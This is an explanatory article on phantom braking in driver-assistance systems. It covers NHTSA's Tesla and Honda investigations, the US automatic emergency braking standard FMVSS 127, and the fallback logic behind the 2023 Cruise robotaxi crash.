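A driver-assistance system uses sensor readings to decide, many times a second, whether to slow the car. The software picks out possible objects in camera images or radar echoes and estimates how likely each is to be real. It then calculates where each object is, how fast the gap is closing and whether the object will be in the car's path. If something is 60 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 30 metres a second, the car has two seconds before a collision. The system slows the car when it calculates that a collision is likely enough.

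An error at any of these steps can cause phantom braking. A sharp-edged shadow can look like a solid object. An overpass can look like an obstacle in the lane, because many car radars measure distance and speed well but height poorly. An oncoming lorry on a bend points straight at the car for a moment, so software that projects its path as a straight line will predict a head-on crash.

The decision threshold determines how many of these errors reach the brakes. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, M the harm from failing to brake for a real one, and F the harm from braking for nothing. Braking does less harm on average when

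p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real obstacle is above 1 per cent. This means it will sometimes brake for an object that is 98 per cent likely to be a shadow. Even a sensible threshold will therefore cause some phantom braking, so phantom braking alone doesn't prove that the engineers made a mistake. But the harm of a false alarm depends on how close the traffic behind is, so a system that doesn't account for that traffic will sometimes use the wrong threshold.

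Waiting for more camera images before braking would prevent many false alarms, since a shadow looks less like a vehicle as the car approaches. But at 70 mph a car travels 31 metres a second, so if the obstacle is real, waiting half a second leaves about 16 metres less in which to stop.

### What caused it in Tesla's cars

The best evidence is NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation. Many owners described sunny conditions, a fast road and shadows on the surface. This is consistent with shadows causing the braking but does not prove it, because drivers also use cruise control on sunny, shadowed roads without incident. NHTSA does not mention overpasses or oncoming lorries, so they remain conjecture as causes in these cars.

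The most disputed possible cause is the removal of radar. Tesla began building some cars without radar in May 2021, according to Not Tesla App's *NHTSA is asking Tesla for more information after 'phantom braking' complaints*, and these cars used only cameras to steer and keep their distance. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's complaint and field data correlated with the change. Electrek, a trade news site, reported that owners of older cars also noticed more phantom braking after a software update moved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, to cameras only. If those owners were right, the new software was a more likely cause than any other difference in the newer cars.

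However, NHTSA dates the rise in complaints to November 2021, about six months after the change. Around the same time, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars for a similar braking fault, according to Fox Business' *Over 750 Tesla drivers report phantom braking when using driving automation systems*. Radar also causes false alarms, so removing it could have reduced one kind of phantom braking while increasing another. A fair test would compare false slowdowns per mile in cars with and without radar on similar roads. NHTSA's closing document contains no such comparison, and the role of radar is still unproven.

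There is better evidence that software contributed. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two updates to the parts of the program that affect unexpected slowing.

### The investigation

NHTSA opened the case on 16 February 2022. The opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), counted 354 complaints over nine months and estimated the number of cars at 416,000. The closing document lists only 314 complaints as of the opening date and doesn't explain the difference. It puts the number of cars higher, at 695,000, probably because Tesla was still building 2022 models when the case began.

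By 4 May 2022 the complaints had reached 758, and NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for information. In a second letter two years later, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (NHTSA, 2024), investigators asked for each car's mileage and software history, and for the speed and deceleration in each incident. They also asked for measurements from 148 clips already judged to show false-positive slowdowns.

NHTSA signed the document closing its investigation on 29 June 2026 and announced the closure on 2 July. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported it the same day. By then NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla 25,731, with some overlap. No complaint recorded a crash, an injury or a death. NHTSA said the hazard to drivers appeared low, but that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

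Its reasoning is based on a typical incident, in which a car travelling at highway speed with cruise control on lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. The car stayed in its lane and did not stop, and the driver usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. According to NHTSA, the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

Those figures range from a gentle slowdown (losing 10 mph over three seconds) to nearly full emergency braking (losing 20 mph in one second). In a complaint quoted in FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'*, one owner described a drop from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second.

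A simple calculation shows when the argument about distance holds. Suppose the driver behind is travelling at the same speed and brakes in the same way after a delay. The gap then shrinks by

lost distance = speed lost × delay

If a car loses 20 mph (8.9 metres a second) and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 metres. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres and is in little danger. A driver half a second behind has about 16 metres and barely avoids a crash. If that driver is looking at a phone and takes three seconds to react, the lost distance doubles to 27 metres and the cars collide.

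NHTSA's reason is therefore sound when the driver behind is attentive and keeps a normal distance, but weak when that driver is distracted or following closely. It also depends on the Tesla driver promptly overriding the slowdown. The closing document gives no measured gaps between cars and none of the deceleration figures NHTSA had requested.

### What the complaints can show

None of the 25,900 reports described a crash, so probably fewer than one in 8,600 reported incidents leads to one. At that rate, the chance of finding no crashes would be only about 5 per cent. The estimate assumes that the reports are independent and that owners report crashes at least as readily as incidents that only frightened them.

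Both conditions are doubtful. NHTSA also lists 3,547 unique vehicles. If that figure covers all the reports, each vehicle averages about seven, and these vehicles make up only half a per cent of the fleet. The reports also come from Tesla owners, and a driver who runs into the back of a Tesla may not know that software made it brake.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often phantom braking happens. The number of complaints depends on three things:

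complaints = miles driven × false slowdowns per mile × share that owners report

NHTSA published only the number on the left. About 95 per cent of the known reports went to Tesla and never reached the regulator, and many owners presumably reported to neither. The share of incidents reported to NHTSA can also change quickly. The agency noted that the complaints it received coincided with the earlier recall, the opening of the investigation and news coverage.

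Complaint counts can be misleading. According to its later figures, NHTSA received 444 complaints in the eleven weeks between the opening of the case and the May letter in spring 2022, more than a third of the total for the whole investigation. Tesla was releasing its two updates during the same weeks. Publicity is a likelier explanation for the high count than the updates making the problem worse, and many of the complaints may have described earlier incidents.

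The later decline needs the same caution. Complaints arrived at about 40 a week in early 2022, but NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in all of 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have reduced phantom braking, and I would guess later software did too, since the fall is so large. But owners may also have got used to it, stopped using cruise control or seen no point in complaining again. NHTSA's closing document does not separate these explanations, although the agency had asked Tesla for the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

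### Honda's cars, which did crash

NHTSA opened a similar investigation of Honda on 21 February 2022, five days after the Tesla one. It concerned the Collision Mitigation Braking System, Honda's automatic emergency braking, in the CR-V and the Accord. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) was based on 278 complaints, six of which reported crashes. In April 2024 NHTSA added newer cars and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it can seek a recall. Click2Houston's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (2024) reported that the investigation covered nearly 3 million vehicles.

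| | Tesla, at closure in 2026 | Honda, at upgrade in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 695,000 | nearly 3 million |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 |
| Complaints to NHTSA per 1,000 vehicles | 1.7 | about 0.4 |
| Complaints to NHTSA alleging a crash | 0 | 31 |
| Crashes from all sources | 0 | 47 |
| Injury incidents from all sources | 0 | 93 |

Tesla owners complained roughly four times as often per car as Honda owners, but none of them reported a crash. If their complaints had mentioned crashes as often as those of Honda owners, they would have reported about 28. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and it shows that the number of complaints is a poor measure of how dangerous the braking is.

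The two investigations covered different systems, which probably explains much of the gap. Tesla's false slowdowns happened under cruise control and similar features, and drivers usually overrode them. Honda's is an emergency braking system, the kind a disputed US federal standard covers, and it can brake hard even when the driver has not switched on any assistance. At least 46 of the Honda injury incidents had no recorded crash, so the braking itself may have injured some people. But these are allegations, and NHTSA said only that the incidents "may relate to the alleged defect".

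In 2024 NHTSA defined the alleged Tesla defect to include unnecessary emergency braking, but in 2026 it described the defect as separate from automatic emergency braking. The absence of crashes in the closed Tesla case is therefore weak evidence about false emergency braking, even in Teslas.

Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the fault or called it normal. A class action on behalf of more than 100,000 drivers reached closing arguments in March 2026, according to Law360's *Kathleen A. Cadena et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc*. Honda's lawyer argued that the system was imperfect but not defective, and the jury found for the company, as the Miami Herald reported.

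Four months later, Honda offered a software update for the same models and years. The first version of the bulletin to dealers, Honda's *Product Update* (2026), attributed unexpected slowing to "software programming issues." A week later, Honda replaced it with a version that said the update was meant to improve the driver's experience by changing when and how much the car slows down. Honda issued the update as a product update, not a recall. NHTSA does not appear to have closed its investigation.

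A smaller case shows more directly how unexpected braking endangers people behind the car. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 258 vehicles after two braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists were injured running into them. According to Reuters' *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles*, the fault occurred when cyclists or motorcyclists were nearby or approaching fast. This was not pure phantom braking, because the cars were reacting to real people, but those people were the ones harmed. NHTSA closed the case in April 2025, after Zoox updated the software.

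### Did the updates cause more missed obstacles?

An update can reduce phantom braking by improving the detector, so that it tells shadows from vehicles more reliably, or by raising the threshold for braking, so that the car misses more real hazards.

Suppose a car has 100 false slowdowns and misses two real obstacles in a million miles. An update that improves the detector cuts the false slowdowns to 10 and leaves the misses at two, while one that raises the braking threshold makes the same cut but increases the misses to six. Complaints about phantom braking would fall equally after either update. Owners might not notice the four extra misses, because an attentive driver brakes for most obstacles before finding out whether the car would have.

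Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published the figures that would show which kind of update Tesla made. A version of NHTSA's second request, dated May 2024, asked for the "expected effectiveness" of each software version (NHTSA, 2024), but the July request, which the closing document cites, left that question out. The closing document also has no count of the times the system slowed correctly or of the crashes it prevented, so readers cannot use it to calculate the net change in risk.

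Some Teslas have failed to respond to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million cars with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance package. It concerns a suspected failure to recognise when the cameras could not see well enough and to warn the driver. But the investigation covered more models and different conditions, and it did not compare software from before and after the 2022 updates, so it can't show that fixing phantom braking made the cars miss more hazards.

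Tesla could answer the question by running the old and new software on the same recorded drives and publishing how often each version brakes needlessly and how often it misses a real obstacle. The recordings would need to include enough real obstacles, such as stopped vehicles in strong shadow, to reveal a rise in misses. Honda could do the same for its 2026 update, which changes when its cars brake and how hard.

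## The US rule on automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking, the kind of system in the Honda investigation, is due to become mandatory on new cars in the United States. In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which sets how well the braking must work. Carmakers objected that cars able to pass its tests would brake unnecessarily more often, and that drivers behind would hit them. NHTSA called this largely speculative and kept the tests. In November 2026, it proposed a two-year delay and asked for data on false braking.

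### What the standard requires

The standard covers cars, vans, pick-ups and other vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded. It has four main parts.

The first is an equipment requirement. At any speed between about 6 and 90 mph, the vehicle must warn the driver and brake by itself when it is about to hit a vehicle ahead. For pedestrians, the range is about 6 to 45 mph. This requirement has no track test of its own, so carmakers certify that their systems meet it.

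The second part is a set of track tests, which a car fails if it touches the target in any run. In some tests, the car approaches a dummy vehicle that is stationary, moving slowly or braking. The top speed in these tests is 50 mph when the car does all the braking, and 62 mph when a robot also presses the brake pedal, imitating a driver who brakes too gently. Other tests use a pedestrian dummy that crosses the road, steps out from behind parked cars, stands still or walks along the lane, sometimes in the dark.

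The third part consists of two false-activation tests, both at 50 mph:

- **Steel plate.** The car drives over a large steel plate of the kind road crews lay across a trench. The plate returns a strong radar echo, which a poor system may take for a vehicle.
- **Pass-through.** The car drives between two stationary dummy vehicles, one on each side of its path. A poor system may decide that it is about to hit one of them.

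The car fails if its automatic braking adds at least 0.25 g of deceleration, or about 5.5 mph every second. So the mildest of the typical Tesla incidents, a loss of 10 mph over three seconds, would pass, and the most severe, a loss of 20 mph in one second, would fail. Neither test includes a shadow, an overpass or an oncoming lorry on a bend.

The car must detect faults in the automatic braking system, including a blocked sensor, and turn on a warning light. Carmakers may not install a switch whose only purpose is to turn off automatic braking.

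### Benefits, costs and the meaning of "practicable"

The standard covers rear-end crashes and crashes with pedestrians. In 2019, American light vehicles were in nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes, which killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000. Motor vehicles also killed 6,272 pedestrians that year. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. It would cost about $354 million a year, or roughly $23 per new vehicle.

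The estimate includes only the improvement over existing systems. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic braking voluntarily, and about 90 per cent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, estimates that these systems halve the number of crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and cut pedestrian crashes by about a quarter. But the 2016 promise covered speeds only up to 25 mph, and most deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds.

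American law requires vehicle safety standards to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be stated in objective terms. Unlike the similarly worded British test, the practicability requirement mainly concerns whether carmakers can comply in time. NHTSA can even require technology that does not exist yet. It argued that the no-contact tests were practicable because one car, which cost less than the market average, came close to passing them all in 2023 without having been designed for them. That car touched the dummy at about 3 mph or less in three of five runs of the hardest braking-vehicle test.

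ALARP requires duty holders to weigh the sacrifice a safety measure involves against the risk, rather than meet a fixed standard. A carmaker whose cars pass the American tests has met Standard 127 even if a cheap change would make them safer, but a British duty holder would usually have to make that change.

### The carmakers' case

Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main US trade body, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. NHTSA (2024) set out their arguments and its replies that November.

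The argument about false braking is that to stop without contact from high speed, a car has to start braking earlier, when it has less evidence that a crash is coming. It will therefore brake more often when no crash is coming, and a driver behind may not react in time.

Toyota said engineers can design a system to allow for bends and parked cars, but not to predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may stop or step back on their own. In both cases, the system may brake for a real obstacle that the car wouldn't have hit. NHTSA counts this as a false positive too, so the dispute covers more than phantom braking.

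The Alliance also cited a simulation of the test in which a pedestrian is hidden behind parked cars. In one version, the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid contact. The Alliance argued that no human driver following the car could react that fast, so a rear-end crash was likely. It said the regulator "should have attempted to quantify this risk" and should have explained why the risk was acceptable.

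The 0.35 seconds is the time the front car has after the pedestrian comes into view, so it doesn't measure the danger to the driver behind. That driver can also use the gap between the cars to stop, and needs the same gap whether the front car took 0.35 seconds to react or a full second. At 30 mph, someone who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels about 20 metres before braking. A driver two seconds behind has 27 metres and can stop, while a driver one second behind has 13 and probably can't. The same would happen if an alert human in front braked hard for the same child.

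The simulation also involves a pedestrian who is actually there, so it shows that correct emergency braking can cause a rear-end crash, which is a countervailing risk. NHTSA pointed out in its reply that the simulation doesn't show how often cars will brake when no one is there. The agency also corrected the hidden-pedestrian test, which had turned out stricter than intended for very narrow vehicles.

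### How much earlier cars must brake

The first step of the carmakers' argument is easier to check. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at speed v, brakes at a constant rate a, and may touch the vehicle at no more than speed u. It must start braking at a distance of

d = (v² − u²) / (2a)

Under the no-contact rule, u is zero. Toyota and Volkswagen wanted NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6 mph (10 km/h). The table uses a braking rate of 9 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, and leaves out the time the brakes take to build up force. The times are how long before impact the car has to begin braking.

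| Speed | No contact | Contact allowed at 6 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 6.9 m, 0.62 s | 6.4 m, 0.58 s |
| 40 mph (65 km/h) | 18.1 m, 1.00 s | 17.7 m, 0.98 s |
| 50 mph (80 km/h) | 27.4 m, 1.23 s | 27.0 m, 1.22 s |

The carmakers are right that the standard requires earlier braking. To avoid a crash at 50 mph, a system has to brake about twice as early as it would at 25 mph, and from four times as far away. In the extra 0.6 seconds, the driver might steer round the obstacle, or a vehicle ahead might finish turning off the road.

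But nearly all of this comes from the higher speed. If the rule allowed contact at 6 mph, a car travelling at 50 mph could wait only another 0.02 seconds before braking, because a car covers little distance while slowing from 6 mph to a stop. Toyota and Volkswagen's proposal would therefore do little to prevent false braking.

Variation between tests matters more. The Alliance said that weather and road temperature can change the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres or more. To pass in poor conditions, a car has to brake up to 0.14 seconds earlier at 50 mph. The Alliance wanted cars to pass if they succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA answered that repeated runs on one track don't address differences between tracks. It also said that earlier brake standards allowed several attempts because human test drivers vary, whereas the new tests use no human braking.

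### The assumption that false braking stays the same

NHTSA replied that the carmakers had offered no data on the likelihood or size of any increase in false braking, and that it knew of no source of such data. Its analysis therefore assumed that cars built to the standard would brake falsely as often as today's cars do. It admitted that dropping this assumption would shrink the estimated benefits. But those benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, so extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to make the costs exceed the benefits. NHTSA noted that it had also left out some benefits, such as fewer collisions with cyclists and animals. It said the law required it to explain the uncertainty and make a reasoned choice, not to remove the uncertainty.

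The agency had good reason to reject an unsupported claim. Carmakers design these systems and are better placed than anyone to measure false braking, yet they submitted no figures. But assuming no change was a weak substitute for data, and it fits poorly with the rest of the analysis. To estimate the benefits, the agency assumed that the whole fleet would improve to match the best car in each test, yet it also assumed that the re-engineering would leave the rate of false braking unchanged.

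Whether the rule causes more false braking depends on how carmakers meet it. NHTSA expected them to improve detection with extra sensors and software that keeps updating its estimate as the car approaches a possible obstacle. But carmakers could also lower the decision threshold for braking, which would raise false alarms, and Standard 127 permits either method. A car that brakes hard for shadows could pass every test in the standard, because neither of the two false-activation tests includes shadows.

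NHTSA could have looked for evidence that passing the tests makes cars brake unnecessarily more often. If it does, the car that nearly passed in 2023 should have drawn more complaints per mile than its rivals, and NHTSA collects those complaints. That same summer, the agency's defect investigators were also asking Tesla for measurements from 148 clips of false slowdowns. Those clips could not have established what would happen under a new standard, but they show that a carmaker can record and classify such events.

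Still, false braking would have to cause many more crashes to outweigh the standard's benefits. In 2019 there was roughly one injury for every four rear-end crashes and one death for every 1,200. At those rates, extra false braking would have to cause about 93,000 more rear-end crashes a year, a 4 per cent increase, to injure as many people as the standard is meant to protect from injury. It would have to cause about 440,000 more, a 20 per cent increase, to kill as many people as the standard is meant to save.

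Honda's record suggests that the real number is far smaller. NHTSA's investigators counted 47 alleged crashes among nearly 3 million cars. Even if all 47 had happened in one year, the same rate across America's roughly 280 million light vehicles would mean about 4,400 crashes a year. Many such crashes may go unreported, so the true figure could be several times higher. But it would have to be about 21 times higher to reach 93,000, and all 93,000 would have to be on top of the crashes that today's systems already cause.

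The difference in severity also favors braking. If one false braking in 1,000 led to a rear-end crash, as in the invented merging example, it would take about 1.2 million false brakings to kill one person. Of the pedestrians whom vehicles killed or injured in 2019, about one in 13 died. A system that brakes for a possible pedestrian can therefore be wrong very often and still save lives.

So the unchanged-rate assumption is probably not exactly right, but the standard would still be beneficial overall even if the assumption were far off. The agency's claim that the extra harm would be "insignificant" because so many cars have automatic braking is weaker. A following car with a good system may stop by itself, but motorcycles and many heavy trucks will not. According to the law firm Sidley, federal agencies proposed a similar requirement for heavy trucks in 2023 and now plan a revised proposal.

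### Whether to allow a low-speed collision

A benefit-cost ratio of 17 to 21 supports having the standard, but a slightly looser one might have kept nearly all the benefit and caused less false braking. NHTSA's estimate for the 6 mph alternative is therefore more useful than the ratio for judging whether this version is the best one.

NHTSA estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death each year. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9 per cent of the benefits from pedestrian braking. Even an impact below 5 mph carries a 75 per cent chance of a minor injury and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one or worse. The estimate assumes that cars built to the looser rule would hit people they would otherwise have missed, though some carmakers might still design their cars to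 stop before contact.

The agency had no reliable total for collisions between vehicles, because serious injuries are so rare at low speeds that its injury data gave implausible results there. It reported that when one vehicle hits another at a closing speed of 10 mph, the chance of a minor injury is about 22 per cent and the chance of a death is about 0.1 per cent.

Far fewer extra rear-end crashes would cancel the no-contact rule's benefits to pedestrians than would cancel the benefits of the whole standard. At the 2019 rates, about 1,200 extra rear-end crashes a year would cause one death, and about 8,500 would cause as many injuries as the rule prevents among pedestrians. An increase of less than half a per cent in rear-end crashes could make the looser rule safer, and the ratio of 17 to 21 does not protect against an increase that small.

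The braking distances support the agency's choice. If the looser rule lets a car wait only a fiftieth of a second longer, it can't prevent much false braking, and it still fails to prevent the 2,192 injuries. The carmakers' worry applies more to the top test speeds, which the Alliance also asked NHTSA to lower. Lowering them would allow much later braking, but it would also remove the requirement to avoid some of the most dangerous crashes. Neither side published an estimate of how false braking changes with the test speed, which would be the most important comparison.

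Toyota and Volkswagen also argued for allowing contact on the grounds that systems need not operate below 6 mph, so NHTSA must already accept collisions at those speeds. The agency called the comparison false. A driver going 5 mph has more time to brake, and may need to squeeze through a crowded car park or push something with the bumper. But once a car has begun an emergency stop, NHTSA expected it to keep braking until the danger had passed.

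### The dispute over airbags

If false braking does occur, NHTSA's approach is to investigate it as a defect and, if necessary, seek a recall. The Alliance thought this unfair. It argued that if the standard itself pushed carmakers towards oversensitive systems, NHTSA should change the standard, as it had done with early airbags.

Those airbags inflated with a fixed force. American tests at the time used an adult-sized dummy with no seat belt, so the bag had to be powerful enough to stop a grown man thrown forward. It could hit a child in the front seat, or a short driver close to the wheel, while it was still inflating. Wiener cites a 1997 count of 32 children and 19 drivers killed by airbags. From 1990 to 2008, airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, nearly nine in ten of them in vehicles built before 1998. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, but the deaths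 led NHTSA to relax its test in 1997 and later to require bags that adjust their force.

NHTSA rejected the comparison with early airbags. Those airbags were dangerous because they could not pass the test the standard required without inflating with a force that could injure someone. Standard 127 does not require a car to brake for an obstacle that isn't there, so false braking would be an engineering failure in trying to meet the standard. That makes it more like the airbag inflators that ruptured and sprayed metal at drivers, which carmakers had to recall. The agency added that good intentions are not a defence against a recall.

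This distinction correctly describes what the two standards require, but it does not show that false braking is avoidable. The airbag standard did not require child deaths either, yet some were a predictable result of meeting its performance requirements with the airbags then available. Whether false braking is an equally predictable result of Standard 127 depends on the detectors available when it takes effect. If they are good enough, false braking is an avoidable mistake, as NHTSA says. If carmakers can pass only by lowering the threshold, it is a built-in side effect and the Alliance's comparison holds. Even the airbag problem stopped being inherent once engineers had airbags that could vary their force.

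The agency also said that defect investigations suit false braking, because the circumstances vary so much from case to case, and that the process had been "effective and workable". Carmakers have recalled vehicles for false braking. But the Tesla investigation took more than four years, long enough for a carmaker to sell several model years of cars, and ended without a recall. The Honda investigation appears to be still open. Recalls also work best for a fault that stands out in one model, and no model would stand out if every maker's cars became slightly more prone to false braking at once.

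### The lawsuit and the 2026 proposal

On 17 January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. Its *Petition for Review* (2025) did not yet give its arguments. The Department of Transportation then postponed the effective date of the November 2024 amendments. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's account from April 2026, reports that the case was on hold. In March the department had told the court that it was preparing to amend the standard and give carmakers two more years.

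On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The proposal would also clarify how far a test speed may differ from its target and add a procedure for checking that a car detects its own faults. The announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, mentions no change to the no-contact requirement. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the proposal.

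In 2024, the agency stressed how fast the technology was improving. In IIHS tests against a stationary vehicle at about 43 mph, the share of cars that avoided it in every run had risen from 10 per cent to 56 per cent in one model year. But in explaining the delay, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that progress had been slower than expected. Early tests of 2025 models showed that cars still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in poor light.

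If that is so, the agency's assumption that well-designed systems would prevent false braking looks weaker than it did in 2024, at least for the original deadline. A carmaker whose detector isn't ready by 2029 has a strong incentive to lower the threshold for braking, because the standard contains many tests for missed obstacles and only two for false alarms. Two more years would reduce that pressure, provided carmakers use them to improve the detector.

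Delaying the standard also carries a risk. If the standard would save 362 lives a year once every car on the road met it, each year's new cars would account for about 362 lives saved over their time on the road. Two years of new cars that fall short would therefore lead to about 720 more deaths, and to about 49,000 injuries that the standard would have prevented or made less severe. These estimates are probably too high, because many cars will improve before the deadline anyway. But they are the right kind of estimates to weigh against the false braking that a delay might avoid, for which there is still no estimate.

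Safety groups opposed the delay on the day NHTSA announced it. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance that includes consumer groups, doctors, police and insurers, called it unnecessary and said it put everyone on the roads in greater danger (*Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, 2026). The group noted that the 2024 standard gave the industry more than five years to comply and that 90 per cent of new cars have some form of automatic braking. It also found it strange that the government was speeding up the arrival of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking, while giving makers of ordinary cars longer to meet a braking standard. It opposed any weakening of the requirements themselves.

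The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts any automatic braking, including systems that would fail the new tests. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 carmakers have now kept their 2016 promise, even for heavy pick-ups and large vans, but that promise covered only low speeds. The point about driverless cars is stronger, though a robotaxi can carry sensors that would be too expensive for a family car.

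NHTSA is asking the public and the industry for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, data it said in 2024 it could not find. Comments are due within 60 days of the proposal's official publication. The most useful replies would come from carmakers whose cars send back driving records. They could report the number of false brakings per million miles, and of rear-end crashes that follow them, for models that pass the no-contact tests and for models that fail. If the models that pass brake falsely no more often than those that fail, the assumption of an unchanged rate was reasonable.

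## Robotaxis that stop or pull over when something goes wrong

Most of the Tesla drivers in NHTSA's investigation could end a false slowdown by pressing the accelerator. A robotaxi has no driver to do that, so its software has to choose a *fallback manoeuvre*, the action a driverless car takes when it cannot safely carry on. The usual choices are stopping in the lane and pulling over, and both have gone wrong in San Francisco. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged an injured woman along the street while pulling over. In 2025 robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, stood still at traffic lights that were out and delayed an ambulance and fire crews.

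### The "minimal risk condition"

A fallback manoeuvre aims to bring the vehicle to what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the industry document defining this term requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest available, and safety is outside the document's stated scope.

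Cruise ranked its fallbacks by how much of the driving system still worked. If a fault put the car's driving at risk, the car would pull over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it would slow gradually while steering away from dangerous places such as junctions. If it lost the whole system, it would brake quickly and stop in its lane.

This order makes sense for faults inside the car, since a car that can't detect its surroundings shouldn't change lanes. But the danger of each manoeuvre also depends on the street. A car that stops in its lane is a small nuisance on a wide, quiet road. On a narrow road it can block an ambulance, and on a motorway another vehicle may run into it. Pulling over protects the traffic behind but increases the risk to anyone beside the car, such as a cyclist, and to anyone trapped underneath it after a collision.

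### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash and filed the results with California's regulators (Cruise, 2024). At about 9:29 pm, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both accelerated. A pedestrian entered the crossing on the far side of the intersection against her signal, walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

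The times below count from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Time in seconds | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) before the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software ordered braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hit her | 18.6 mph |
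| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stopped | 0 |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with her underneath | Rising to at most 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detected a mismatch in wheel rotation and ordered a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) | 0 |

The car's first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona could look through the car's cameras, but when they connected, within five seconds of the impact, it was already pulling over.

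Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, and that it did not respond to earlier signs of danger. Both can be right, because braking that quickly requires an almost instant reaction, and Exponent assumed that even a driver expecting a hazard needs at least 1.1 seconds. They agree that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have dragged her by driving on without checking.

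### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software located the impact from the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand. The pedestrian was so low and close that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe, and chose to pull over. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact.

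The second error was in the robotaxi's map. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was even after misjudging the impact.

Exponent found no broken sensor or software malfunction. The software had stopped tracking the object as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because Cruise's rules treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The engineers had planned for the possibility that the car had hit a person, but hadn't been careful enough about where that person might be.

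As with the braking threshold, the right choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If driving on with someone under the car does 1,000 times as much harm as staying in the lane when nobody is there, the car should stay whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.1 per cent. Cruise's software settled on one location for the impact and acted on it, without allowing for even a small chance that someone was under the car. Yet a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop.

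Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driving systems. It said the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The remedy was a software update that would have kept the car stationary in the October crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

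Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such crash by then was between 5 and 39 per cent, so Cruise was either somewhat unlucky or too optimistic. The fault would also have mattered more as the fleet grew. Waymo's cars have now driven 271 million miles without a human driver, and the same fault would be expected to cause between three and 27 such crashes over that distance.

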